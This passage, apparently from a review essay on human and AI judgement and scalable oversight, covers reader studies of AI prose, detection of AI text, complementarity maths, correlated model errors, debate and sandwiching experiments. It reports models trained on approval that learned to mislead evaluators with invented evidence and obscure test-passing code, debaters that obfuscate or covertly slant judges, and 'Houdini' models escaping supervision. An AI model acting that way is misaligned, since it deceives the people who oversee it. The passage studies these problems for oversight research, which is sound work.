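| Trained on the author: closer in style | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Trained on the author: better written | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |

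Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly report odds ratios, which make these preferences look stronger. They divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two options, the second odds are the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. The 74 percent in the table corresponds to odds of less than three to one, but an odds ratio of 8.16. The percentages for the models that received only instructions were converted back from odds ratios.

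Three writers and 19 general readers judged each pair of passages. When the AI had only instructions, the writers usually preferred the human passage, while the general readers slightly preferred the AI's. If the researchers had pooled all the judges' choices on writing quality, about 53 percent would have favoured the AI, which looks like a near tie and hides the difference between the groups.

The general readers hardly agreed with one another. If both passages are equally popular, their kappa of 0.08 means that two readers choose the same one about 54 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for the writers, whose kappa was 0.41. But the general readers' choices were not random, because as a group they tended to prefer the AI's writing in both conditions.

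*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the reasons that the same writers and 131 lay readers gave for their choices. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

The writers agreed with each other more, but that does not prove they were right. Their similar training could have made them better judges of prose, or it could have given them the same taste or prejudices. A literary magazine would have good reason to prefer their verdict. The son might care more about the general readers' verdict, because they have more in common with the people at the funeral.

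The writers' verdict also changed once the AI was trained on an author's complete works. A few weeks later, the researchers interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which of the passages they had preferred were written by AI. Some began to question their own criteria for good writing, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

The 4,320 judgements in the second condition involved only 30 AI passages, one from each author's model, and another attempt by the same model might have been better or worse. But the result was consistent across authors. For 28 of the 30, readers chose the AI passage as better written more than half the time, although general readers made 21 of every 24 of those judgements. The study is also weak evidence about original work or whole books, since the writers were imitating someone else in short passages.

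Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages and 54 percent preferred the AI's. With that many readers, random error is negligible. But the readers chose to take the quiz, and the newspaper picked the passages.

### What a panel of experts can settle

The consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, is a standard way to use expert judgement in the psychology of creativity. People with experience in a field independently rate a set of works relative to one another, and each person rates them in a different random order. The researcher gives them no definition of creativity and afterwards checks that their ratings agree.

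This prevents several errors. Judges cannot influence one another, nobody's work suffers in every ranking because it followed a masterpiece, and the researcher does not have to reduce good writing to a checklist. But the agreement it requires is weaker than it sounds. If the average correlation between two judges is r, the reliability of the average rating from k judges is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With ten judges and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to 0.71, just above the 0.7 that researchers usually consider acceptable. A panel can therefore reach that threshold even when any two of its judges barely agree.

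A reliable panel average means that another panel of similar experts would probably rank the works in a similar order. General readers might still rank them differently, and the experts might all share a bias. Because the ratings are relative, they also cannot show whether the whole set is poor, or whether this year's best AI story is better than last year's. To compare the two years, the same judges would have to rate both years' stories together.

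### Recognising AI writing

Researchers hide who wrote each passage because raters may score a text lower or higher if they think an AI wrote it. Hiding this works only if raters cannot tell from the text.

Between 2021 and 2024, most studies found that people could not reliably tell AI writing from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises several of these studies. In six experiments with 4,600 participants, people identified AI-written self-descriptions 50 to 52 percent of the time, which is about chance. Training raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, a 2020 model, only to about 55 percent. With poetry, readers were right 46.6 percent of the time and rated the AI's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Specialists often did little better. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which peer reviewers did not do significantly better than chance on research abstracts. According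 to *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57 percent of AI texts and 64 percent of human ones.

Experience of using AI to write seems to matter much more than expertise in the subject. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to label magazine and newspaper articles as human or AI-written. Each human article had an AI counterpart with the same title and about the same length. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57 percent of the AI articles and 52 percent of the human ones, so they were close to guessing, although their average confidence was 4 out of 5.

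One person in the first group used language models every day to edit text and got almost everything right. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who did about as well. On average, the five flagged 93 percent of the AI articles and 4 percent of the human ones. Over the whole study, their majority vote was wrong about one article in 300, even though some of the AI articles had been reworded to avoid detection. The five looked for words that AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic structure and vague, optimistic endings.

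The vote concealed some large individual failures. When the researchers switched to o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study, one of the five people identified only five of its 30 articles as AI-written, and none of the 30 it wrote to sound more human. The other four outvoted this person. Five people are too few to show how common the skill is, and the clues they used may disappear as models change.

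Other recent results are closer to the old ones. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found no significant difference between readers' scores for human and AI news. Readers improved over their first 15 to 20 texts, but after about 30 they became less accurate and increasingly called everything fake. Studies that ask people for many judgements should therefore vary the order of the items, so that tired raters don't always give the same items worse marks.

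Some experienced readers can recognise AI writing, which complicates the comparison between writers and general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through Pangram, an automatic detector that had been about as accurate as the five experienced readers on Russell and colleagues' articles. It flagged 97 percent of the passages from models that had only instructions, and 3 percent of those from models trained on an author. In the instructions-only condition, the more strongly Pangram flagged a passage, the less often the writers chose it. This link was much weaker for general readers. The writers may have recognised the AI passages and marked them down, or they may have disliked the same clichés that the detector picks up. The density of clichés explained about 16 percent of the link for the writers. The researchers would have needed to ask the writers, at the time, who they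 thought had written each passage to find out how much of the rest was prejudice.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

Shared errors are easier to measure on questions with reference answers than on eulogies. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used such questions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* to test whether training a model to win human approval makes its mistakes harder to spot.

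In one task, a small language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. The reference answers came from people who had read the passages without a time limit. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. The reference was a full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

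The researchers then trained the models with rewards that stood in for human approval. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one based on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

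After training, people approved of the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models were hardly any more accurate. Instead, people missed more of the models' mistakes.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
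| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Three minutes was very little time for the reading task, and people misjudged more than 40 percent of the answers even before the training. With the second reward model, the error rate rose to 58.5 percent, which is worse than chance. A larger panel would not have helped, because voting amplifies an error that most people make.

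The evaluators did not become careless after the models were trained. They still used the full three minutes, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the tests the students thought of. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

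It is less clear that ordinary training would have the same effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it cut the stories off after fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from the shortened stories. The reward models were not given the stories. The model being trained therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check its answers, so it could only learn to sound convincing.

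Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as it had in their rerun of the original set-up. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about a third of the problems.

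Wen's team defended the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies also shorten texts during training, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. That fairly describes some human supervision, but their paper had presented the set-up as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

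The human measurements are still valid. People approved more of the wrong answers after the model's training, and they did not know that anything had changed. The experiment cannot show how often a competent developer would cause this by accident. OpenAI's withdrawn update is better evidence on that question, since it was a real product whose training used real users' approval. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on user feedback has misled people in practice.

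### A wrong mark with an AI's name on it

People may also judge an answer differently because they know an AI produced it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolated this effect by changing only the label.

The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the mark was too harsh. The others saw one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI grading system, then asked what mark the teacher would give.

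Teachers were less willing to correct a proposed mark that was too harsh when they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it. Those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.58 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.38 points for those who thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50).

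With the lenient mark, the label had no significant effect. The estimate was −0.11, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41, so an effect as large as the one for harsh marks is still possible. However, the researchers report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

The proposed mark influenced the teachers more than its stated source did. It was three points off, and the teachers could see which answers were correct. Yet even those who thought it came from a colleague corrected only about half of the error when the mark was too harsh and a third when it was too lenient. Some teachers may have weighed the five answers differently, but the results held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

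Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the AI's harsh marks because they saw it as competent. This is doubtful, because the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both situations. They also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some teachers may have been justifying their choices.

Each teacher marked one exercise in a survey, and the mark did not affect a real student. The task was also unusually easy, since teachers could find the error by counting the correct answers. It measured whether they would overrule a mark they could correct. In ordinary grading they would first have to work out which answers were wrong, and the uncertainty might make them rely on the AI more or check its work more carefully.

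## Theory: when AI help should improve a human judge

In the Greek experiment, teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. Other kinds of AI help may make people better judges, but that depends partly on what "better" means.

### Three yardsticks

Suppose a historian answers a long list of yes-or-no questions about local history after seeing an AI assistant's answer to each. An evaluator with the reference answers can check whether she is more accurate with the AI's help than on her own. The evaluator can also compare her accuracy with the deference baseline, the accuracy she would reach by always accepting the AI's answer. Researchers call it complementarity when she and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. Another measure is her error-catching rate, the share of the AI's wrong answers that she corrects.

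These yardsticks can disagree. To see why, it helps to split her accuracy in two, as Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, do. Let a be the AI's accuracy, q₁ the person's accuracy when the AI is right, and q₀ the person's accuracy when it is wrong. Then

person's accuracy = a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀,

and q₀ is the error-catching rate.

In an invented example, the AI is right on 80 percent of questions. Without seeing its answers, the historian is right on 70 percent of the questions the AI gets right (q₁) and 50 percent of those it gets wrong (q₀), because questions that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for her too. Her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 66 percent. When she sees the AI's answers and explanations, she agrees with it more often, so q₁ rises to 90 percent and q₀ falls to 25 percent. Her accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25,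 or 77 percent.

The help has made her 11 points more accurate, but she catches half as many of the AI's errors as before, and she would score 80 percent by accepting everything. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time and q₁ and q₀ stayed the same, help would raise her accuracy from 69 to about 87 percent. That gain is larger, but her accuracy would be eight points below the 95 percent she would get by accepting everything.

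To beat that baseline, she must correct more errors than she introduces:

(1 − a)·q₀ > a·(1 − q₁).

If a judge catches a quarter of the errors of an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, she is more accurate than the AI alone only if she overrules less than about 6 percent of its correct answers. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, that limit falls to 1.3 percent.

For someone who just wants correct dates in a book, overall accuracy is the right measure. An overseer whose approvals train the AI has more reason to care about q₀, because the AI is rewarded for every error she approves. But q₀ is not useful on its own, since she could catch every error by rejecting every answer. Studies of AI help therefore need to report both q₀ and q₁. Shi and colleagues reported both and found that the kinds of help they tested were associated with a higher q₁ and a lower q₀.

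### What perfect routing could add

Instead of giving the historian the last word, an organisation could use routing, which means deciding question by question whether to take her answer or the AI's. Routing can only help on questions where exactly one of them is right. Shi and colleagues call the share that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong the opportunity, and the share that the person gets wrong and the AI gets right the risk:

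opportunity = (1 − a)·q₀

risk = a·(1 − q₁).

Let b be the share of questions that the person and the AI both get right. The person's accuracy is b + opportunity, and the AI's is b + risk. A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either has it, scores b + opportunity + risk. It beats the AI by the opportunity and the person by the risk, so its gain over the more accurate of the two is the smaller of opportunity and risk.

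| | AI 80% accurate, person unaided | AI 80% accurate, person aided | AI 95% accurate, person unaided | AI 95% accurate, person aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's accuracy | 66% | 77% | 69% | 86.75% |
| Opportunity | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Risk | 24% | 8% | 28.5% | 9.5% |
| Perfect routing | 90% | 85% | 97.5% | 96.25% |

In both cases, the help made the historian more accurate but lowered the highest accuracy that routing questions between her and the AI could reach, because she repeated more of the AI's mistakes. A good enough router would therefore get more accurate results with her unaided answers.

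No real router is perfect, though. Suppose a router uses the person's answer on a fraction s of the opportunity questions and a fraction t of the risk questions. It beats the AI only if s × opportunity is greater than t × risk. With the unaided historian and the 80 percent AI, s must be more than 2.4 times t. With the 95 percent AI, s must be more than 11.4 times t, because there are fewer AI errors to find among more correct answers.

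The obvious signal for a router is confidence. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that confidence alone can't guarantee a gain, even when everyone's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often they are right. Any fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one. Here is an invented example:

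| Questions | Person's confidence | Person right | AI's confidence | AI right | Right by following the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 80% | 100 | 90 |
| 100 | 80% | 100 | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 25 | 80% | 0 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| **All 225** | | **190 (84%)** | | **190 (84%)** | **180 (80%)** |

The person and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. The person, for example, is 80 percent confident on 125 questions and right on 100 of them. But whenever the two disagree, the less confident one is right. Calibration describes a person's average accuracy over all the questions she answers with a given level of confidence, and she may do much worse on the ones where the AI disagrees.

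The theorem leaves one exception. A calibrated party who is completely certain is always right, so it is safe to let one party decide and the other overrule only obvious mistakes. Peng and colleagues argue that any other guarantee needs either independent predictions or data on when each party has been right. Collecting such data takes reference answers, which the historian would have to go back to the archive to find.

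### When everyone makes the same mistakes

If the historian's errors were unrelated to the AI's, q₁ and q₀ would be equal. The gap between q₁ and q₀ shows how much the two sets of errors overlap. In the invented case with the 80 percent AI, help raises the correlation between her errors and the AI's from 0.17 to 0.62, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same questions. By this measure, the aided historian is about as independent of the AI as another AI would be. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between the errors of people and AI models.

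Correlation matters just as much when she asks a second assistant to check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that two checkers both accept. If they accept p₁ and p₂ of the false claims separately, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one checker accepts 10 percent of false claims and a second accepts 5 percent. If their errors are independent, the second checker stops 95 percent of the false claims that the first let through, and only 0.5 percent of all false claims get past both. If the first checker also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, the second stops only half of what the first let through, and 5 percent get past both.

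Models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. That baseline is too low, because some wrong answers tempt everybody, and mistakes in the answer key would also make good models look wrong together. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

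Large panels of models therefore add less than their size suggests. If each pair of k judges has an error correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, and a user without the answer key wouldn't know which model to believe.

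Choosing a checker from a different company may do little to reduce shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose slightly. For individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so it makes more sense to look for an accurate checker than an unrelated one.

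An evaluator can detect some shared errors without reference answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger than 72, they must share a mistake. But if both accept only the false statement, the evaluator can't distinguish them from two models that agree on the truth.

### Checking and criticism

All this concerns help that mainly gives the person another opinion. The case for better help starts from the idea that checking is often easier than producing. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples such as a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build although anyone can quickly see whether it works. But a few minutes of clicking will not reveal whether the website leaks passwords. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that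 spotting some false claims takes essentially the same expertise as producing the right answer. For example, the historian needs an afternoon in the archive whether she is finding the date of the bridge or checking it.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that judging creative work is especially easy compared with producing it, because a writer has to search for something both good and new. But the judgement is only approximate, so choosing the eulogy that seems best out of several raises the expected quality without guaranteeing a good one. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a judge whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality gained half as much from choosing among many candidates as a perfect judge would.

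A critic can make checking easier by pointing to a specific flaw. Finding a bug in 2,000 lines of code may take a day, while confirming that line 340 divides by zero takes a minute. Whether this helps overall depends on how the person responds to mistaken criticism. Suppose the historian, whose unaided q₁ is 70 percent and q₀ is 50 percent, now gets a critic instead of the AI's answers. When an answer is wrong, the critic finds the flaw 60 percent of the time, and she can confirm 80 percent of those flaws. She therefore catches 48 percent of the errors she would have missed, and q₀ rises to 74 percent. But when an answer is right, the critic raises a false objection half the time, and one in five of these persuades her. She therefore rejects a tenth of the correct answers she would have accepted, and q₁ falls to 63 percent.

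With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.74, or 65.2 percent, slightly lower than without the critic. The measures disagree again, but in the opposite direction, since she catches many more errors and is no more accurate. If only one false objection in 20 persuaded her, her accuracy would be 69.4 percent. To help her, the critic therefore has to point out flaws she can check in the time she has, and she has to be able to dismiss flaws that aren't there.

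### Debate

In a debate, a second AI can answer the critic. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

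"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge has to settle only the last point in dispute, rather than compare everything about the two places.

Irving and colleagues used the theory of computation to show how much debate could expand what a judge can check. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰, which is too many to count one by one. She also states how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After 100 rounds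 a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime, which is easy. Alice cannot win with a false total against a perfect opponent, even though the judge never counts the primes.

A judge with limited time who examines one proposed answer can solve any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If the judge instead watches a perfectly played debate, they can solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is probably much larger. But the proof assumes that the judge is an algorithm that makes no mistakes, rather than a human, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

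Irving and colleagues worry that a human judge may hold a false belief that no single line of argument will correct, or may fail to follow a long debate as a whole even if they can check every step. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, but this would not help if most of them shared the false belief.

The debaters themselves must also find truth easier to defend than error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can fail. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many difficult subclaims, at least one of them false. The honest debater may know there is a mistake but be unable to find it. This obfuscation arose unplanned in earlier trials of debate.

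The solution gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice breaks her argument into subclaims, and Bob only estimates how likely each one is. To win, Alice must find a subclaim where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can locate the flaw in an argument, Bob wins, so Alice gains nothing by hiding one. However, Bob also defeats correct arguments in which a small change in the subclaims' probabilities would overturn the conclusion. The guarantee still depends on correct human judgements at the end.

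Trials of debate have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate with AI judges and found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

A judge can reach the correct verdict and still be misled about something else. For example, a debater could win the argument about the bridge using only true statements, chosen to make the mayor of the time look corrupt. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can slant each statement too slightly to affect who wins, while the information it covertly passes to the judge about another matter grows with the number of rounds. All three yardsticks would miss this because they score only the verdict.

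### Who checks the helper?

The obvious objection to all these methods is that the helper needs checking too. If another AI checks it, that AI needs checking as well, and so on.

The best reply is that a judge can use evidence from an assistant without trusting the assistant. If an assistant only tells the historian that the bridge opened in 1874, she has to trust it, but if it sends her to a page of the county newspaper that reports the opening, she can read the page herself. She doesn't need to know how the assistant found the page, and the work takes her five minutes instead of an afternoon.

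This works less well for evidence that the helper leaves out. Next week's paper may report that a flood had delayed the opening, but she won't look there if nobody mentions it. A second helper with an incentive to contradict the first might find the report, unless both overlook the same things. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* makes the general point that adding critics who share a blind spot can't reduce errors below a level set by that blind spot. Reducing them further requires something new, such as another source, a different tool, human expertise or a formal check.

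### Supervising in stages

Some researchers hope to use the chain of checkers instead of avoiding it. People would supervise a modest AI, which would supervise a slightly stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model each step as a game between a Guard, who supervises, and a usually more capable Houdini, who tries to escape supervision. They rate both with Elo scores, the system used in chess:

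chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G and H are the players' ratings at that game. A Guard rated 400 points below Houdini wins one time in eleven.

Every step of the chain has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the game gives the Guard a 300-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and the final system is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. That Guard would be 100 points behind if it supervised the final system directly, and would win 36 percent of the time. With one system in between, each Guard is 100 points ahead and wins 64 percent of the time, so both win 41 percent of the time. With four shorter steps, each Guard wins 76 percent of the time, but all four win only 33 percent of the time because there are more steps that can fail.

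Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings by having language models play four games, then calculated the best chain for a 400-point gap in general ability. The estimated chance of success was 51.7 percent for judging debates, 13.5 percent for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0 percent for finding malicious code, and 9.4 percent for a role-played escape from an AI company. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time.

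These are rough estimates for simple games. The Guards were AI models rather than people, the Houdinis deceived because they were instructed to, and the calculation extends trends from models that are now old. It also treats the steps as independent, but a failure at one step could make failure at the next more or less likely.

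## Experiments with AI dialogue, critique and debate

To test whether AI help makes people better judges, researchers need questions that those people cannot reliably answer but others can. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model's knowledge lies between that of lay people and that of experts. The lay people try to get reliable answers from the model without consulting the experts, who grade the results only at the end. This resembles a situation everybody may one day face, with a system whose knowledge exceeds any expert's, except that in the experiment experts can still identify the lay people's mistakes.

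### Four people and a chatbot

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version at Anthropic. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of experts, and participants could only chat with the model, an early assistant. One group answered exam questions from MMLU. The other answered questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and 100 without it.

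| | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, with the best automatic prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People chatting with the model | 75% | 77% |
| The same people's votes, weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did much better than either alone, a result called complementarity. But each figure for people comes from only four participants. Each group originally had five, but one person in each did far better than the rest without help (84 and 89 percent). Bowman and colleagues excluded those two because sandwiching needs people who lack the model's knowledge. The exclusion is defensible, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

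The participants saw the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would not. With the model's help, they also became slightly overconfident on the exam questions. Their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent, going from slightly below their accuracy to slightly above it. Bowman and colleagues did not think that chatting with a model would be enough to supervise more capable models.

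### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts some years later in *Confirmation Bias*. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. The gap was wider in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, with averages of 3.6 messages for correct answers and 5.8 for incorrect ones. Accuracy was highest when people had not consulted the model at all.

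Longer conversations with the model went with more mistaken answers, though one might expect the opposite if cross-examining the model exposed its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. The transcripts fit this explanation but do not prove it, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes whatever strategy people used.

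A rough calculation shows how far the simple strategy could go. Suppose that people know the answers to a share k of the exam questions and guess among four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy of 57.2 percent then gives

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, so k ≈ 0.43.

If they accept the model's answer on the other 57 percent of questions, and it is right on 57.2 percent of those, their accuracy is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756.

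The participants reached 75.4 percent. The match is this close partly by luck, because the model may have been less accurate than its average on questions whose answers people did not know, and people could get better answers from it by questioning it well. Still, participants could have made the whole gain on the exam questions without finding a flaw in anything the model wrote.

The strategy does catch errors, but only on questions where the person already knows better than the model, and there are fewer of these as models improve. If a later model knew everything these participants know and were right on 90 percent of the remaining questions, people who answered what they knew and deferred on the rest would score about 94 percent. The model would get the same score alone, and they would catch none of its mistakes. With this strategy, people simply defer to the model on questions they can't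 answer themselves, which is where oversight is needed most.

For the stories, by contrast, participants could not know the answers in advance because the science fiction was obscure, and Recchia and colleagues found no relation between the length of a conversation and its result (4.53 messages for right answers, 4.54 for wrong ones). The same calculation would predict an accuracy of 72 percent, but the participants reached 77 percent. Their notes suggest that they did so by asking the model for a quotation that contained the answer and looking for it in the text, or by searching the story for an unusual word the model had mentioned. They used the model to find evidence they could check themselves, much as the historian could read the newspaper page that an assistant had found.

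### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban, subjects that few lay people know. All the questions had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after chatting with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half the participants saw the model's arguments for both answers before the chat.

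People were right 55 percent of the time unaided, 69 percent after chatting with the model, and 73 percent after the chat if they had seen the arguments. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, and people who hadn't seen the arguments would have done significantly better by always accepting its first answer.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of the paper, gives enough detail to calculate how often people caught the model's errors. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38 percent) answered it correctly. Participants also rejected roughly 100 of the model's 576 correct answers. Some of the 72 successes had little to do with supervision. In 20 cases the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat, and a few people chose the right answer by clicking the wrong button. In 40 cases, about a fifth of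 the 192, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them.

Seeing the arguments for both answers made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and the overall gain in accuracy was too small to rule out chance. This is still the most promising result in the two experiments, because it suggests that seeing a case for the other answer can make people rely less on the model's answer.

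The second experiment gave people much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The freelancers stated a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, stated a new probability, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes before giving a final one. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. Half of them also received research guidance, a list of questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

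People with the guidance were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for people without it and 75 percent for GPT-4 on its own. The guidance may have been poor. Experts judged that only 39 percent of its questions were likely to lead a lay person towards the truth when GPT-4 was wrong.

More worryingly, when GPT-4 was wrong, its answer made people more confident in the wrong option, and they were more confident still after 20 minutes of trying to verify it. This may reflect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, notice and believe whatever supports what one already thinks. Many participants said they had found nothing against the AI's answer, and they counted this in its favour. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". But their searches were never likely to find the contrary evidence, so finding none should hardly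 have changed their confidence.

Bias may not be the whole explanation. On some of these questions, the web pages that a lay person finds may point to the wrong answer, which would also mislead somebody who had never seen GPT-4's answer. But the results of another ten people, who did the research without any AI, suggest that something also went wrong when people combined the two sources. These ten were right 73 percent of the time, about as often as GPT-4 alone, and the best two scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. People who had both sources did no better than either source alone, though they should have done better unless the two sources mostly failed on the same questions.

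These experiments used models from 2023, and the judges were lay people assessing claims in fields where even a good search may not settle a question. An expert would presumably have known what contrary evidence to look for. Recchia and colleagues say their negative results apply only to the simple methods they tried.

### A critic for code

When a critic points to a specific flaw, the judge doesn't have to search for it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested this on code that ChatGPT had written for users. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to quote a passage of the code and explain what was wrong with it.

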